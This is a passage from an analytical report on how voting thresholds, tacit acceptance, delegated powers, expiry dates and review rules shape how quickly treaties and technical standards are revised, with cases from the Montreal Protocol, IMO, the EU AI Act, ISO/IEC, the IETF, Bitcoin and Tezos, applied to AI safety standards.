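| London, June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (25 months) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (19 months) |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (26 months) |

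The timing of the adjustments was also more predictable. After the Montreal meeting, the United Nations (1997) could announce that the adjustments would apply in six months, whereas the amendment had to wait for enough countries to ratify it.

Studies of constitutions lack a comparison like this, in which the same countries adopt texts under two procedures at the same meeting. But it measures the delay caused by ratification, not by a high threshold, because a two-thirds vote could adopt either kind of text. Amendments also deal with harder subjects, which may be another reason governments took longer over them.

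A minority can block changes even by the easier route. In 1987, the two-thirds majority for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest users could stop one. The London amendment, as published by UNEP, replaced that condition with a requirement for majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting, so either group can now block an adjustment alone.

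Adjustments can't extend the treaty to a new class of chemicals. Manufacturers replaced many of the original chemicals with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Because HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, the parties needed an amendment to control them. Countries first proposed one in 2009 and agreed on one in Kigali on 15 October 2016. It took effect on 1 January 2019, including for Canada (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019). Agreement took seven years and ratification a little over two, so a faster procedure would have removed only the smaller part of the delay.

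An AI standard built the same way could quickly tighten its limits for chatbots but would need a full amendment to cover agents. That is a serious weakness, because new kinds of system are a major reason AI standards go out of date.

### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is the main safety treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. IMO adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments put all of these amendments into a new treaty, which took effect in May 1980, more than 13 years after IMO adopted the first of them.

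The 1974 treaty introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. IMO adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the governments. The amendment counts as accepted after a set period, usually two years and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

Apart from the tonnage condition, blocking an amendment takes the same number of governments under the new rule as under the old one. Suppose 90 governments are parties to the treaty. Under the old rule, 60 had to accept an amendment, so 31 could block it by not accepting. Under the new rule, 31 have to object to block it. If 40 accept, 10 object and 40 never reply, the amendment fails under the old rule and passes under the new one.

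IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. This suggests that many of the governments that did not accept amendments in the 1960s had no objection but never completed the formalities.

The tacit route isn't always that quick. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists amendments that IMO adopted on 20 May 2004 and took effect on 1 July 2006, just over two years later. Amendments adopted in May 2016 didn't take effect until 1 January 2020. According to i-law, three later sets, the last from May 2018, took effect on that same day, so the delay probably came from IMO's choice of a common date.

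IMO still requires explicit acceptance for changes to its own founding treaty. Its members voted in November 1993 to enlarge its governing council, and the change took effect nine years later, in November 2002, according to i-law. That was slow, but nobody's safety depended on a larger council, and IMO uses a faster procedure for most technical rules on ships.

ISO and IEC have less to gain from tacit acceptance, because their standards need no ratification and their ballots already exclude abstentions from the count. They could replace the enquiry and the final vote with a single period for objections to a committee's change, but that would save weeks rather than years. Tacit acceptance would help more if governments wrote AI safety limits into a treaty.

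### Delegated powers in the AI Act

A legislature can also let another body update the details. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may empower the Commission to change the law's "non-essential elements", while only the Parliament and the Council may change the essential ones.

The AI Act, as published in 2024, gives the Commission several of these powers. It can add uses of AI to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education, and update the annexes on technical documentation. It can also change the training compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk. The Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

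That number can go out of date because developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years. It would be just as capable, but the presumption would no longer apply to it.

To use one of these powers, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

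An ordinary amendment to the Act needs majorities in both the Parliament and the Council, and four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it in the Council. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The same four governments can't stop it, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting.

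In July 2022, the Parliament voted on whether to object to a delegated act in which the Commission had added some gas and nuclear power to the EU's list of sustainable investments. The objection needed 353 votes and received 278, with 328 against. It would also have failed under a simple majority rule.

Delegation isn't always much faster than legislation. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That took about seven months, while the objection period alone for a delegated act can last six. But governments wanted those changes urgently, and the original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication.

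ISO already has maintenance agencies update some of its lists. One agency maintains the country codes in ISO 3166, such as FR and JP. It added a code for South Sudan in August 2011, a month after independence. The agency avoids most disputes by following the United Nations' decisions about country names. An agency that maintained a list of AI safety tests would have no comparable authority to follow, and its choices could cost companies a lot of money.

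Delegation also moves the risk of delay to the agency. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, a supermajority rule can protect an agency that corrects drift. The same rule can also protect an agency that leaves an outdated threshold in place.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

If a text has an expiry date, it lapses when members can't agree on a new one. A member who likes the existing text can therefore no longer keep it just by blocking every amendment, and has to help pass a new text or accept whatever replaces the old one.

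When the four most lenient members of the nine-member committee never change their minds, the six-vote rule keeps the standard at 50 even after three years, when the median member wants 80. Suppose the standard expires at that point, and having no standard counts as level 0. The pivotal voter prefers 40, which is 40 points above having no standard, and will therefore accept anything up to 80. The median member can propose 80, and it passes.

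The same expiry clause can remove a useful standard. If all four lenient members preferred 10, the pivotal voter would accept nothing above 20, and the committee would have to choose between a very weak standard and none. Without the expiry date, the standard would stay at 50.

Two American laws with expiry dates show how such a law can be renewed or lapse. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to fund its reviews of new medicines. The authority expires every five years, and Congress renewed it each time from 1997 to 2022, usually with new review targets. If the fees stopped, the agency would lose staff and companies would wait longer for decisions, so both sides want renewal. Congress also set a ten-year limit on the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that it passed in 1994, and the ban ended in September 2004. Its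 opponents preferred no ban to a revised one, so they only had to let it expire.

Companies might support renewing an AI safety standard if they needed a current one to sell their systems. Providers of high-risk AI in Europe do need one to some extent, because a harmonised standard makes it cheaper to prove compliance. Companies would have less reason to support renewal if expiry ended the requirement to test. A drafter can reduce the risk that the standard lapses by choosing a fallback that the lenient members dislike, such as a stricter set of limits.

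Compulsory reviews are a weaker tool, because the old text stays in force if a review leads to no change. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing, but not to change it. A review makes someone look at the evidence, which helps when members are just busy but does little against a member who benefits from the delay. The Commission's delegated powers combine both devices. They last five years and then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

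### Making tightening easier than loosening

A body can also require more votes to loosen a standard than to tighten it. Suppose tightening takes five of the nine members and loosening takes seven. The core then runs from 50 to 70, compared with 30 to 70 if both take seven. Five members can now tighten a lax standard between 30 and 50, while strict standards remain as hard to loosen as before.

Unequal thresholds also help a committee recover from a bad decision. If loosening and tightening a standard both take seven votes, strong temporary pressure can permanently cut it from 50 to 40. If tightening takes only five, the committee restores the standard to 50 as soon as the pressure passes.

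The original Montreal Protocol had an arrangement of this kind. It required countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A deeper cut also needed two thirds of the parties voting, but they had to represent only half of consumption. Countries with 40 per cent of consumption therefore had enough weight to protect the scheduled halving but not to stop a deeper cut. The parties never tested the higher threshold, because they soon agreed on deeper cuts.

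The AI Act makes its list of high-risk uses harder to shorten than to extend, through conditions instead of votes. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use falls in one of the listed areas and is at least as risky as those already there. To remove one, it has to show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal wouldn't reduce the overall level of protection. The procedure for objections is the same for additions and removals.

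Unequal thresholds can also backfire, as they did with Dziuda and Loeper's three voters, because members may refuse a stricter test if they expect never to get rid of it. An expiry date on the new test would reduce that fear, but members would have to renew the test to keep it.

### The Commission's 2026 proposal on standards

The European Commission is trying to speed up the whole system. The regulation now in force dates from 2012, and Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, describes critics' complaints about its "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software". The Commission announced the reform in January 2025. In a call for views that September, it said it wanted standard-setting to be faster, more responsive to policy needs and more inclusive (European Commission, 2025). It published the proposal on 6 October 2026, 21 months after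 announcing the reform, and the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main measures:

- Standards that the Commission requests would have clearer deadlines.
- Companies could use interim deliverables to help show compliance while the full standard is unfinished.
- The Commission could fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules that it adopts itself.
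- Standards bodies outside the official European ones could contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.
- The system could make more use of outside technical specifications, under set conditions.

The Commission estimates that these measures together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. That average covers standards for everything from construction products to cybersecurity. Four years would still be slow for AI, since task lengths that double every six months grow 256-fold in that time.

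None of the measures that EUbusiness lists lowers the share of votes a standard needs. Common specifications could still weaken a blocking minority by changing what happens after a deadlock. Under the seven-vote rule, three of the nine members can hold a standard at 35 against the other six. If the Commission can impose 60 when the committee deadlocks, those three can no longer keep the standard at 35 by refusing to change it. The committee can't replace 60, because 60 also lies in the core. The fallback would therefore speed up the process and transfer power to the Commission, which would get its own text.

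The AI Act already allows this in limited circumstances, such as when the standards bodies reject the Commission's request or miss its deadline. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (May 2025) sought similar powers under seven other product regulations. Industry groups replied in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) that this would create a "parallel structure" and undermine the partnership between companies and public authorities. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* of fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extended common specifications before the wider reform. These objections come partly from organisations that would lose influence, but a Commission text written without the companies' engineers could well be worse than a late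 standard.

### Lobbying on the faster route

An easier amendment procedure gives companies more reason to lobby. Suppose a laxer test would save a company €10 million. A lobbying campaign with a 5 per cent chance of winning that change through the slow procedure is worth at most €500,000 to the company, while one with a 30 per cent chance through the faster procedure is worth up to €3 million. Frequent updates also favour organisations that can afford to attend every meeting.

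Small firms already complain about their role in standardisation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomes the reform's aims but asks for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that SMEunited, one of the two, had argued in October that the proposal could reduce these firms' role to supporting EU legislation. The proposal does strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society and academics, but that duty doesn't cover the cost of an expert's time.

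Companies lobby under slow procedures too, and often need only a blocking minority, as American employers did when they kept their health plans exempt from state regulation. Under a faster procedure, a company that wants a laxer rule must at least win a decision, and opponents can see the company's win if the record is public.

Public records are therefore an important safeguard, and European AI standards may not have enough of them. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on how openly the bodies writing these standards work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Requiring evidence would also help, because a company would find it harder to get a limit weakened if every change had to rest on a published assessment, as Montreal adjustments do.

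### Where the core ends

Splitting a standard also creates a dispute over which parts belong to the core. A number that looks like a detail can largely determine how many models the standard covers. If the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, far fewer models would fall under the presumption of systemic risk, even though the wording of developers' duties would not change.

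European courts have had to settle such disputes. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on patrolling the EU's sea borders because its rules on matters such as intercepting ships involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. Austria challenged the delegated act on gas and nuclear power, and the General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025, more than three years after the Commission adopted the act. The act stayed in force during the lawsuit, so this caused uncertainty but did not delay the rules.

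Drafters can avoid many of these disputes by listing what the easier route can change. The Montreal Protocol does this, since a chemical is either on its lists or not. A standard could also limit the size of each change, for example by letting the easier route multiply or divide the compute threshold by at most three in a year. Raising it a hundredfold would take at least five years or a full amendment. Such limits make abuse harder, but they also restrict the response to a sudden jump in capabilities, and drafters have to choose them before knowing how large the jumps will be.

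### When members disagree about what is stricter

Unequal thresholds only work if people can tell whether a change tightens or loosens the standard. That can be hard when a change affects more than one harm. Switching to HFCs helped the ozone layer but hurt the climate, so whether it counted as tightening depended on which harm a country cared about more.

AI standards raise the same difficulty. Suppose a committee replaces a fixed test of 1,000 questions with two weeks of open-ended attempts by experts to make a system misbehave. The new test may find more dangers, but its results depend on the experts and are harder to compare. Dropping a test that every system has learned to pass looks like loosening, though it may not reduce safety. Members could also combine a stricter disclosure rule with a weaker testing rule and call the package a tightening.

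Someone then has to decide which direction an amendment moves the standard. Some California ballot measures allow only amendments that further the measure's purpose, which can leave that decision to the courts. A standards body could let the committee's chair decide, but the chair's decision would then matter as much as the vote.

The simplest solution is to use the lower threshold only for changes that clearly make the standard stricter, such as shortening the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to five, and the higher threshold for every disputed change. Members would also have to vote separately on each part of a package of amendments. These rules would keep weaker requirements from passing as stricter ones, but replacing a test method would usually still need the higher threshold, even when the old method no longer works.

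## How often standards are revised under supermajority rules

Supporters and critics of high thresholds largely agree that a body will rarely revise its texts if changes need two thirds or more of the votes. They disagree about whether the old texts remain adequate. Counting revisions can't settle that disagreement without some measure of how much the technology has changed.

The view that habit and disagreement matter more is easier to test. If it is right, bodies with the same threshold should revise at very different speeds, and a single body should slow down when its members' interests diverge, even under the same rule. People who want different rules for different parts of a standard would expect small updates to be fairly common and changes to the basic design to be rare.

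### Review dates at ISO and IEC

Every ISO or IEC standard has a stability date, until which users can expect its text to stay the same. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives, the committee sets this date, at most five years ahead for a first edition. Before that date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. If it confirms the standard, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, and it can confirm the same standard any number of times. A standard published in 2026 and confirmed in 2031 might not need another compulsory review until 2043.

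ISO used to review its standards more often, at least every five years according to a description of the practice held by the OECD. If a standard's committee had done nothing by then, a ballot went automatically to all of ISO's members. The longer interval saves work on standards that rarely need changing, and a committee can still start a revision at any time. However, members who would rather not discuss an outdated standard can now avoid doing so for longer.

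Publicly Available Specifications need only a simple majority, but their time limit is stricter. After six years at most, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document or let it lapse. To become a full standard, it must meet the two-thirds and one-quarter conditions. A narrow majority can therefore put requirements into force quickly, but has at most six years to win over enough other members to make them a full standard.

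ISO publishes monthly lists, titled *International Standards in process*, of the standards it has issued, confirmed and withdrawn. A researcher could use them to count how many reviews end in each result. Existing research already allows a rough estimate of how many reviews of Japan's national standards end in withdrawal.

### Time spent drafting and time spent voting

ISO has offered its committees several timetables. An older ISO planning sheet lists an accelerated track of two years and a default track of three, both under the same voting conditions as today. *Opplæringstrinn II*, training notes from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, shows tracks ranging from nine to 36 months.

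Under the 2026 Directives, committees set their own target dates, but the central office cancels any project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months. The office can grant one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results doesn't count toward the limit.

Committees sometimes underestimate how long a revision will take. In November 2023, ISO registered a revision of ISO 7372, a directory of trade data elements, with a 24-month schedule. Three months later the project leader thought this was too short, and the committee extended the schedule to 36 months, with publication due in November 2026, according to ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024). The enquiry ballot was due in September 2025, so the schedule left most of the first two years for work before any vote on the draft.

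Standards have on average taken longer to develop than the default track allows. *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards* (Tamura, 2018) cites 1996 research that put the average for international standards at about seven years. The standards that ISO published in 2002 had taken 3.6 years on average. ISO attributed the improvement mainly to more mature first drafts. It also acknowledged that some projects had run out of time, been cancelled and come back at a later stage, which could make the average look shorter than it was.

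IEC (2026) counted 1,832 active projects and 824 publications in 2025, which allows a more recent estimate of how long IEC projects take. If projects start and finish at a steady rate, dividing active projects by annual publications gives an average length of about 2.2 years. This estimate is rough because some projects are cancelled and some publications need much less work than a new standard.

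Voting takes up a small part of this time. The Directives set these limits for the steps that follow once a committee has agreed on a draft:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Preparing the draft for the enquiry | Up to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry vote | 12 weeks |
| Preparing the final text | Up to 16 weeks |
| Sending it to the national bodies | Up to 12 weeks |
| Final vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Up to 6 weeks |

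The two votes take 18 weeks, while editing and administration can take 50. The votes take up about a tenth of a 3.6-year project.

Lowering the threshold could save time, though it would not shorten either vote. Fewer drafts would fail, and each failure can add another eight weeks of voting plus the time needed to rewrite the text. Drafters could also spend less time satisfying objectors before the enquiry. This second saving might be much larger, but a timetable doesn't show its size because negotiation and technical work happen in the same meetings.

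### How many standards change each year

The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* gives the number of new and revised standards in 2024, based on the organisations' own figures. ASTM International writes standards for more than 90 industries.

| Body | Total standards | New in 2024 | Revised in 2024 | Revised as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 20,953 | 1,126 | 671 | 3.2% |
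| IEC | 7,617 | 455 | 320 | 4.2% |
| IETF | 7,661 | 120 | 47 | 0.6% |
| ASTM | 12,960 | 148 | 1,706 | 13.2% |

At these rates, the average ISO standard would go 31 years between revisions, the average IEC standard 24 years and the average ASTM standard less than eight. The IETF's figure is harder to compare, because the IETF normally replaces old documents with new ones instead of revising them. The counts also depend on definitions. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* reports 1,533 new standards for the same year, which matches neither the World Bank's number of new standards nor its total of new and revised ones.

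ASTM revises about four times as large a share of its standards as ISO does, although its main committees need 90 per cent of the votes cast. One likely reason is that ASTM withdraws a standard if the committee doesn't renew its approval within eight years. ASTM's members may also disagree less, since a better way to test concrete seldom threatens anyone's business. ASTM's record is evidence that frequent revision is possible under a very high threshold, but it doesn't show how much is due to the eight-year limit and how much to the subject matter of the standards.

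### How long standards survive

Annual counts don't show how long individual standards last or what replaces them. Several economists have examined both with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that a standard will end in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that chance varies with the standard's features.

*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2007) found that how long standards last depends on the country and on how fast the technology develops. Standards have shorter lifetimes in fields with more patent filings. This is some evidence that standards don't ossify completely, because standards bodies respond when technology moves faster, but it doesn't establish that they respond quickly enough.

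*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, tracked 3,551 international information and communication technology standards, issued between 1988 and 2008, until 2010. It distinguished two kinds of change. In an upgrade, a new version of the same standard takes over from the old one. For example, the 2000 version of the MPEG-2 video standard combined several corrections and amendments to the 1996 version, and new equipment still worked with old discs. In a replacement, the standards body withdraws the standard without a direct successor, usually because a different technology has overtaken it.

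Their data cover about 36,000 standard-years, each being one standard in force for one year. The bodies replaced 367 standards in that time, or about 1 per cent a year, while upgrades ran at between 3 and 4 per cent a year. Even in a fast-moving field, a typical standard could go decades without a new version. Upgrades, which are small updates, were three or four times as common as replacements, which change the basic design. People who favour separate rules for details would expect that difference, although these bodies had no easier vote for upgrades.

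The study mainly examined essential patents, which cover inventions that anyone following a standard must use. Baron and colleagues compared similar standards with and without such patents. The standards with essential patents had 21 replacements and 350 upgrades, whereas the record of those without would have predicted 42 replacements and 192 upgrades. After further adjustments, essential patents were associated with a 60 per cent lower rate of replacement.

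The likely explanation is that patent owners earn royalties as long as the standard lasts, which gives them a reason to pay for improvements and to oppose a new standard that leaves their invention out. Formal standards bodies work by consensus, so the owners can hold out for compensation from whoever is promoting the successor. The consensus threshold gives them this power, but it can't explain the difference between patented and unpatented standards, because each body applies the same threshold to both.

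Baron and colleagues also found that rapid technical progress made standards bodies more likely to replace a standard instead of upgrading it, which suggests that upgrades are less effective for catching up. A safety standard could also struggle to catch up if its new versions only improved the existing tests.

Tamura studied 14,148 Japanese national standards, of which 4,508 had been withdrawn. Japanese law requires a review every five years, yet the standards had lasted about 30 years on average. That implies roughly 85,000 reviews in total, of which only about one in 20 ended in withdrawal. This is a rough estimate, partly because the study left out standards less than five years old, but compulsory reviews clearly didn't lead to rapid turnover.

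Lifetimes varied greatly by subject. Compared with civil engineering standards, and after adjusting for other features, the withdrawal rate was:

- less than half as high for automotive engineering;
- 1.7 times as high for AI-related standards;
- 1.8 times as high for other information processing;
- 2.1 times as high for management systems.

The AI group contained only 105 standards, mostly on image processing and databases, so it is weak evidence about today's models. Tamura concluded that standards in slow-moving fields could be reviewed less often, which is close to what ISO and IEC now allow.

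Two of his other results complicate the argument that test methods go out of date faster than the rest of a standard. Standards for measurement lasted longer than standards for production or for designs and symbols. Standards that Japanese laws refer to were withdrawn at less than 3 per cent of the rate of other standards. Legislators may choose stable standards to cite, but withdrawing a cited standard can also mean changing the law, an obstacle separate from any committee vote. A European standard that gives companies a presumption of conformity could become hard to remove for the same reason.

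### Why the internet's standards slowed down

The best evidence on disagreement comes from the IETF. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; final version 2012) examines why it took longer and longer to agree on standards between 1993 and 2003. Over that period the internet turned from an academic network into a large business. The share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001. One working group on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two companies were fighting over that market.

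Simcoe begins with a bargaining model in which some delay is useful. Each member of a committee sponsors a design. At every meeting, the members pay a cost to take part and may come up with a better design. Whoever has the best design then proposes it as the standard, and can offer the others concessions, such as cheap licences. If anyone refuses, the committee meets again.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the committee loses 2 points for each meeting it holds, and the quality of the best new design from each meeting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

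| The committee accepts | Average number of meetings | Average quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first design | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| Any design above 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Any design above 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |

The best rule is to accept any design above 80. Accepting the first design is a mistake, because a few more meetings would probably produce a much better one. Waiting for a design above 90 would add 5 points of quality, but the extra meetings would subtract 10.

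In Simcoe's model, a committee follows the best rule if its members care only about quality, or if the winner can compensate the losers without waste. But when companies gain from having their own designs chosen and concessions are a poor substitute for winning, the sponsor of a losing design has a reason to reject a good proposal, in the hope of having the best design at the next meeting. The result is the one in the last row of the table, a slightly better standard that arrives too late.

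To test this, Simcoe needed to separate commercial conflict from other causes of delay. Companies may be drawn to technically difficult subjects, which would take longer even if everyone agreed. So he used the IETF's nonstandards, which describe an experiment or give background information. The same working groups produce them through the same publication process as standards, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over their contents.

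He measured commercial interest by the share of email domains on a group's discussion list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared how much delays rose with that share for standards and for nonstandards. For example, if an extra percentage point was associated with 9.8 more days for standards and 2 more for nonstandards, he would attribute the difference of 7.8 days to conflict.

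He estimated that each percentage-point rise in private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a typical standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, so the increase added about 234 days, or nearly eight months. The effect was larger for standards close to user applications, where technology was changing faster. Submissions from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors were less willing or able to make concessions.

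Simcoe analysed the 2,601 drafts, out of 3,521 in the full dataset, that were revised at least once. Standards took 774 days on average and nonstandards 595. Both slowed down, standards by 49 days a year and nonstandards by 31. Much of the slowdown therefore affected documents that people had little reason to fight over. More complicated technology and overloaded reviewers could both have contributed. The IETF relies on volunteers, and regular participants give it about nine hours a week, according to the World Bank.

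Authors who meet fierce resistance to a standard can publish it as a nonstandard instead, which weakens the comparison. Simcoe tried to correct for this by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version of each draft, since authors use them mainly in documents they intend as standards. The correction fails if those words are also more common in drafts that were more ambitious from the start.

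The IETF decided by rough consensus throughout, so a change of threshold can't explain why it slowed down. This supports the view that disagreement matters more than the rule, at least for changes over time within one body. But the rule may still have contributed to the slowdown, because disagreement delays a committee only if the people who disagree can hold it up. In the nine-member example, wider disagreement protects more texts from amendment under a seven-vote rule but not under simple majority rule. The IETF might have slowed down less if its working groups could have decided by bare majority, although it would then have had to decide who counted as a member.

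Simcoe measured the time from a draft's first submission to its last revision, so the delays he found come from writing, reviewing and arguing, and include no formal ballot. Judging a committee by its speed alone is risky, because his model implies that a faster committee may be settling for worse designs.

### Bitcoin and Tezos

Standards bodies rarely publish enough to link each vote to a threshold and a date. Records for digital currencies are detailed enough, because the rules are software and anyone can check when it changed. Although upgrades to these currencies are not safety standards, they change technical rules that many parties with conflicting interests have to share.

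In Bitcoin, operators called miners add batches of transactions, called blocks, to a shared record. For the upgrades listed here, miners signaled in their blocks when their software was ready. An upgrade was locked in once the required share of 2,016 consecutive blocks, about two weeks' worth, carried the signal.

| Upgrade | Required share | Signalling began | Share reached | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
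| Relative time locks | 95% | May 2016 | June 2016 | July 2016 |
| Segregated Witness | 95% | November 2016 | August 2017 | August 2017 |
| Taproot | 90% | May 2021 | June 2021 | November 2021 |

Relative time locks and Segregated Witness both needed 95 per cent support. The time locks, which were uncontroversial, reached it in about seven weeks. Segregated Witness took almost nine months. It became part of a bitter dispute over how many transactions Bitcoin should handle, and for months its support stayed far below the threshold.

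Miners broke the deadlock in July 2017 by activating a separate rule with a lower threshold, 80 per cent of a shorter run of blocks. Under that rule they rejected any block that didn't signal for Segregated Witness, so the remaining miners had to signal or lose their income. Some users had also threatened to reject non-signalling blocks from August. A minority of just over 5 per cent could therefore hold up the upgrade only as long as the majority tolerated the delay.

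Taproot, which improved privacy and made complex transactions cheaper, took effect almost four years after a developer publicly described the idea in January 2018. Signalling took about six weeks of that time, and a planned waiting period took another five months. Developers spent most of the rest designing, reviewing and testing the code and deciding how to activate it. Taproot met little opposition, so its quick approval is poor evidence that a 90 per cent threshold is better than a 95 per cent one.

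Tezos has a formal amendment procedure written into its software. Participants who validate transactions vote in proportion to the currency they hold or that others have entrusted to them. An upgrade must pass two ballots, each requiring a minimum turnout and 80 per cent of the yes and no votes to be in favour. This is stricter than ISO's requirement, yet the Tezos rules change several times a year. Athens, the first upgrade adopted by vote, took effect in May 2019, and Rio, the eighteenth, in May 2025. The average gap between upgrades was just over four months.

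This case is hard to reconcile with the claim that high thresholds cause ossification, though the threshold has mattered at least once. In 2023, voters rejected the first version of the Oxford upgrade, and a revised version took effect in February 2024, almost eight months after the previous upgrade.

Critics of high thresholds can reply that Tezos has unusual advantages. A few funded developer teams write most of the proposals, so voters nearly always have a finished text to vote on. The procedure takes about ten weeks, and the teams can work on the next upgrade in the meantime. Most voters want the currency to gain value, and those who dislike its direction can sell their holdings. People who distrust frequent changes may never have bought any. A country whose companies would lose from stricter AI tests has no similar way out, so it has more reason to stay on the committee and vote no.

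These advantages explain why the record is compatible with the voting models, in which a high threshold blocks little if members want similar things. They also narrow the ossification argument. Anyone who expects an 80 per cent rule to prevent revision has to show that members are divided and that someone has drafted a better text.

### Measuring the threshold itself

None of these records isolates the effect of the voting rule. Bitcoin lowered its threshold from 95 to 90 per cent, but the upgrades before and after the change differed too much in content and controversy for a fair comparison. A standards body that changed its threshold would provide better evidence if it had kept records for several years before and after the change. For each draft, the records would need to include the date of the first version, the result of every ballot, and the changes drafters made to win over objectors.

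ISO and IEC provide a partial substitute, because the same committees use different thresholds for different documents. Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications can both contain requirements, and both go through an eight-week ballot, but a Technical Specification needs two thirds of the participating members' votes and a Publicly Available Specification needs a simple majority.

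Directly comparing the speed of the two routes would be misleading, since committees choose the simple-majority route when they are in a hurry. A researcher could instead borrow Simcoe's method and test whether the difference in speed is larger in committees whose members disagree more. A larger difference in those committees would suggest that the two-thirds rule causes delay, because urgency alone should produce about the same difference in all committees. However, divided committees might also use the simple-majority route for different subjects than united ones do. Assigning projects to the two routes at random would solve that problem, but few committees would agree to it.

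## Whether supermajority rules keep out capture

Supporters of high thresholds argue that a company can't easily persuade two thirds of a committee. However, a company that only wants to keep an outdated text needs fewer votes to block an amendment as the threshold rises.

On the nine-member committee, passing a change takes five votes under simple majority rule, six under two thirds and seven under three quarters, while blocking one takes five, four and three, respectively. A company rarely has to win over every member it needs, because some usually agree with it already. Suppose three members want weaker tests and six want stricter ones. To weaken the tests, the company has to win over two more members under simple majority rule, three under two thirds and four under three quarters. To stop the six from tightening them, it needs two more under simple majority rule, one more under two thirds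 and no more under three quarters.

### When someone bids against the company

Companies seldom pay committee members directly for their votes, but they can spend money on influence by sending experts, hosting meetings or promising investment. Political scientists treat all of this spending as the price of a vote.

That price depends on who else is bidding. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) analyse a contest between two buyers. The first wants a change and makes offers to members. The second wants to keep the status quo and can respond with better offers. Groseclose and Snyder show that a coalition larger than a bare majority can be cheaper for the first buyer, because the second has to win back more of its members. Earlier models mostly predicted that a buyer would pay for only a bare majority.

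Suppose that the nine members don't care about the outcome, that a change needs five votes, and that the opponent will spend up to €10 million to stop it. If the company pays five members, the opponent has to win back only one, so the company must pay each of the five €10 million, for a total of €50 million. If it pays six, the opponent has to win back two, so €5 million each is enough and the total falls to €30 million. Paying all nine costs only €18 million, because the opponent would have to win back five of them at €2 million each.

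A company that wants to block a change can use the same method, except that the change's supporters now bid second. If there are n members, a change needs k votes, and the rival has a budget of W, then passing the change costs nW/(n − k + 1) and blocking it costs nW/k.

| Votes needed | Cost of passing a change | Cost of blocking a change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €18 million | €18 million |
| 6 | €22.5 million | €15 million |
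| 7 | €30 million | €12.9 million |
| 9 | €90 million | €10 million |

*Nine indifferent members and a rival who will spend up to €10 million.*

Both costs are multiples of the rival's budget, so a high threshold gives little protection when nobody can afford to oppose the company. Under the seven-vote rule, passing a change costs three times what the rival will spend, which is only €300,000 if the rival is a consumer group with €100,000. This weakness is serious for AI safety standards because developers know what a new test will cost them, while the people it would protect are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

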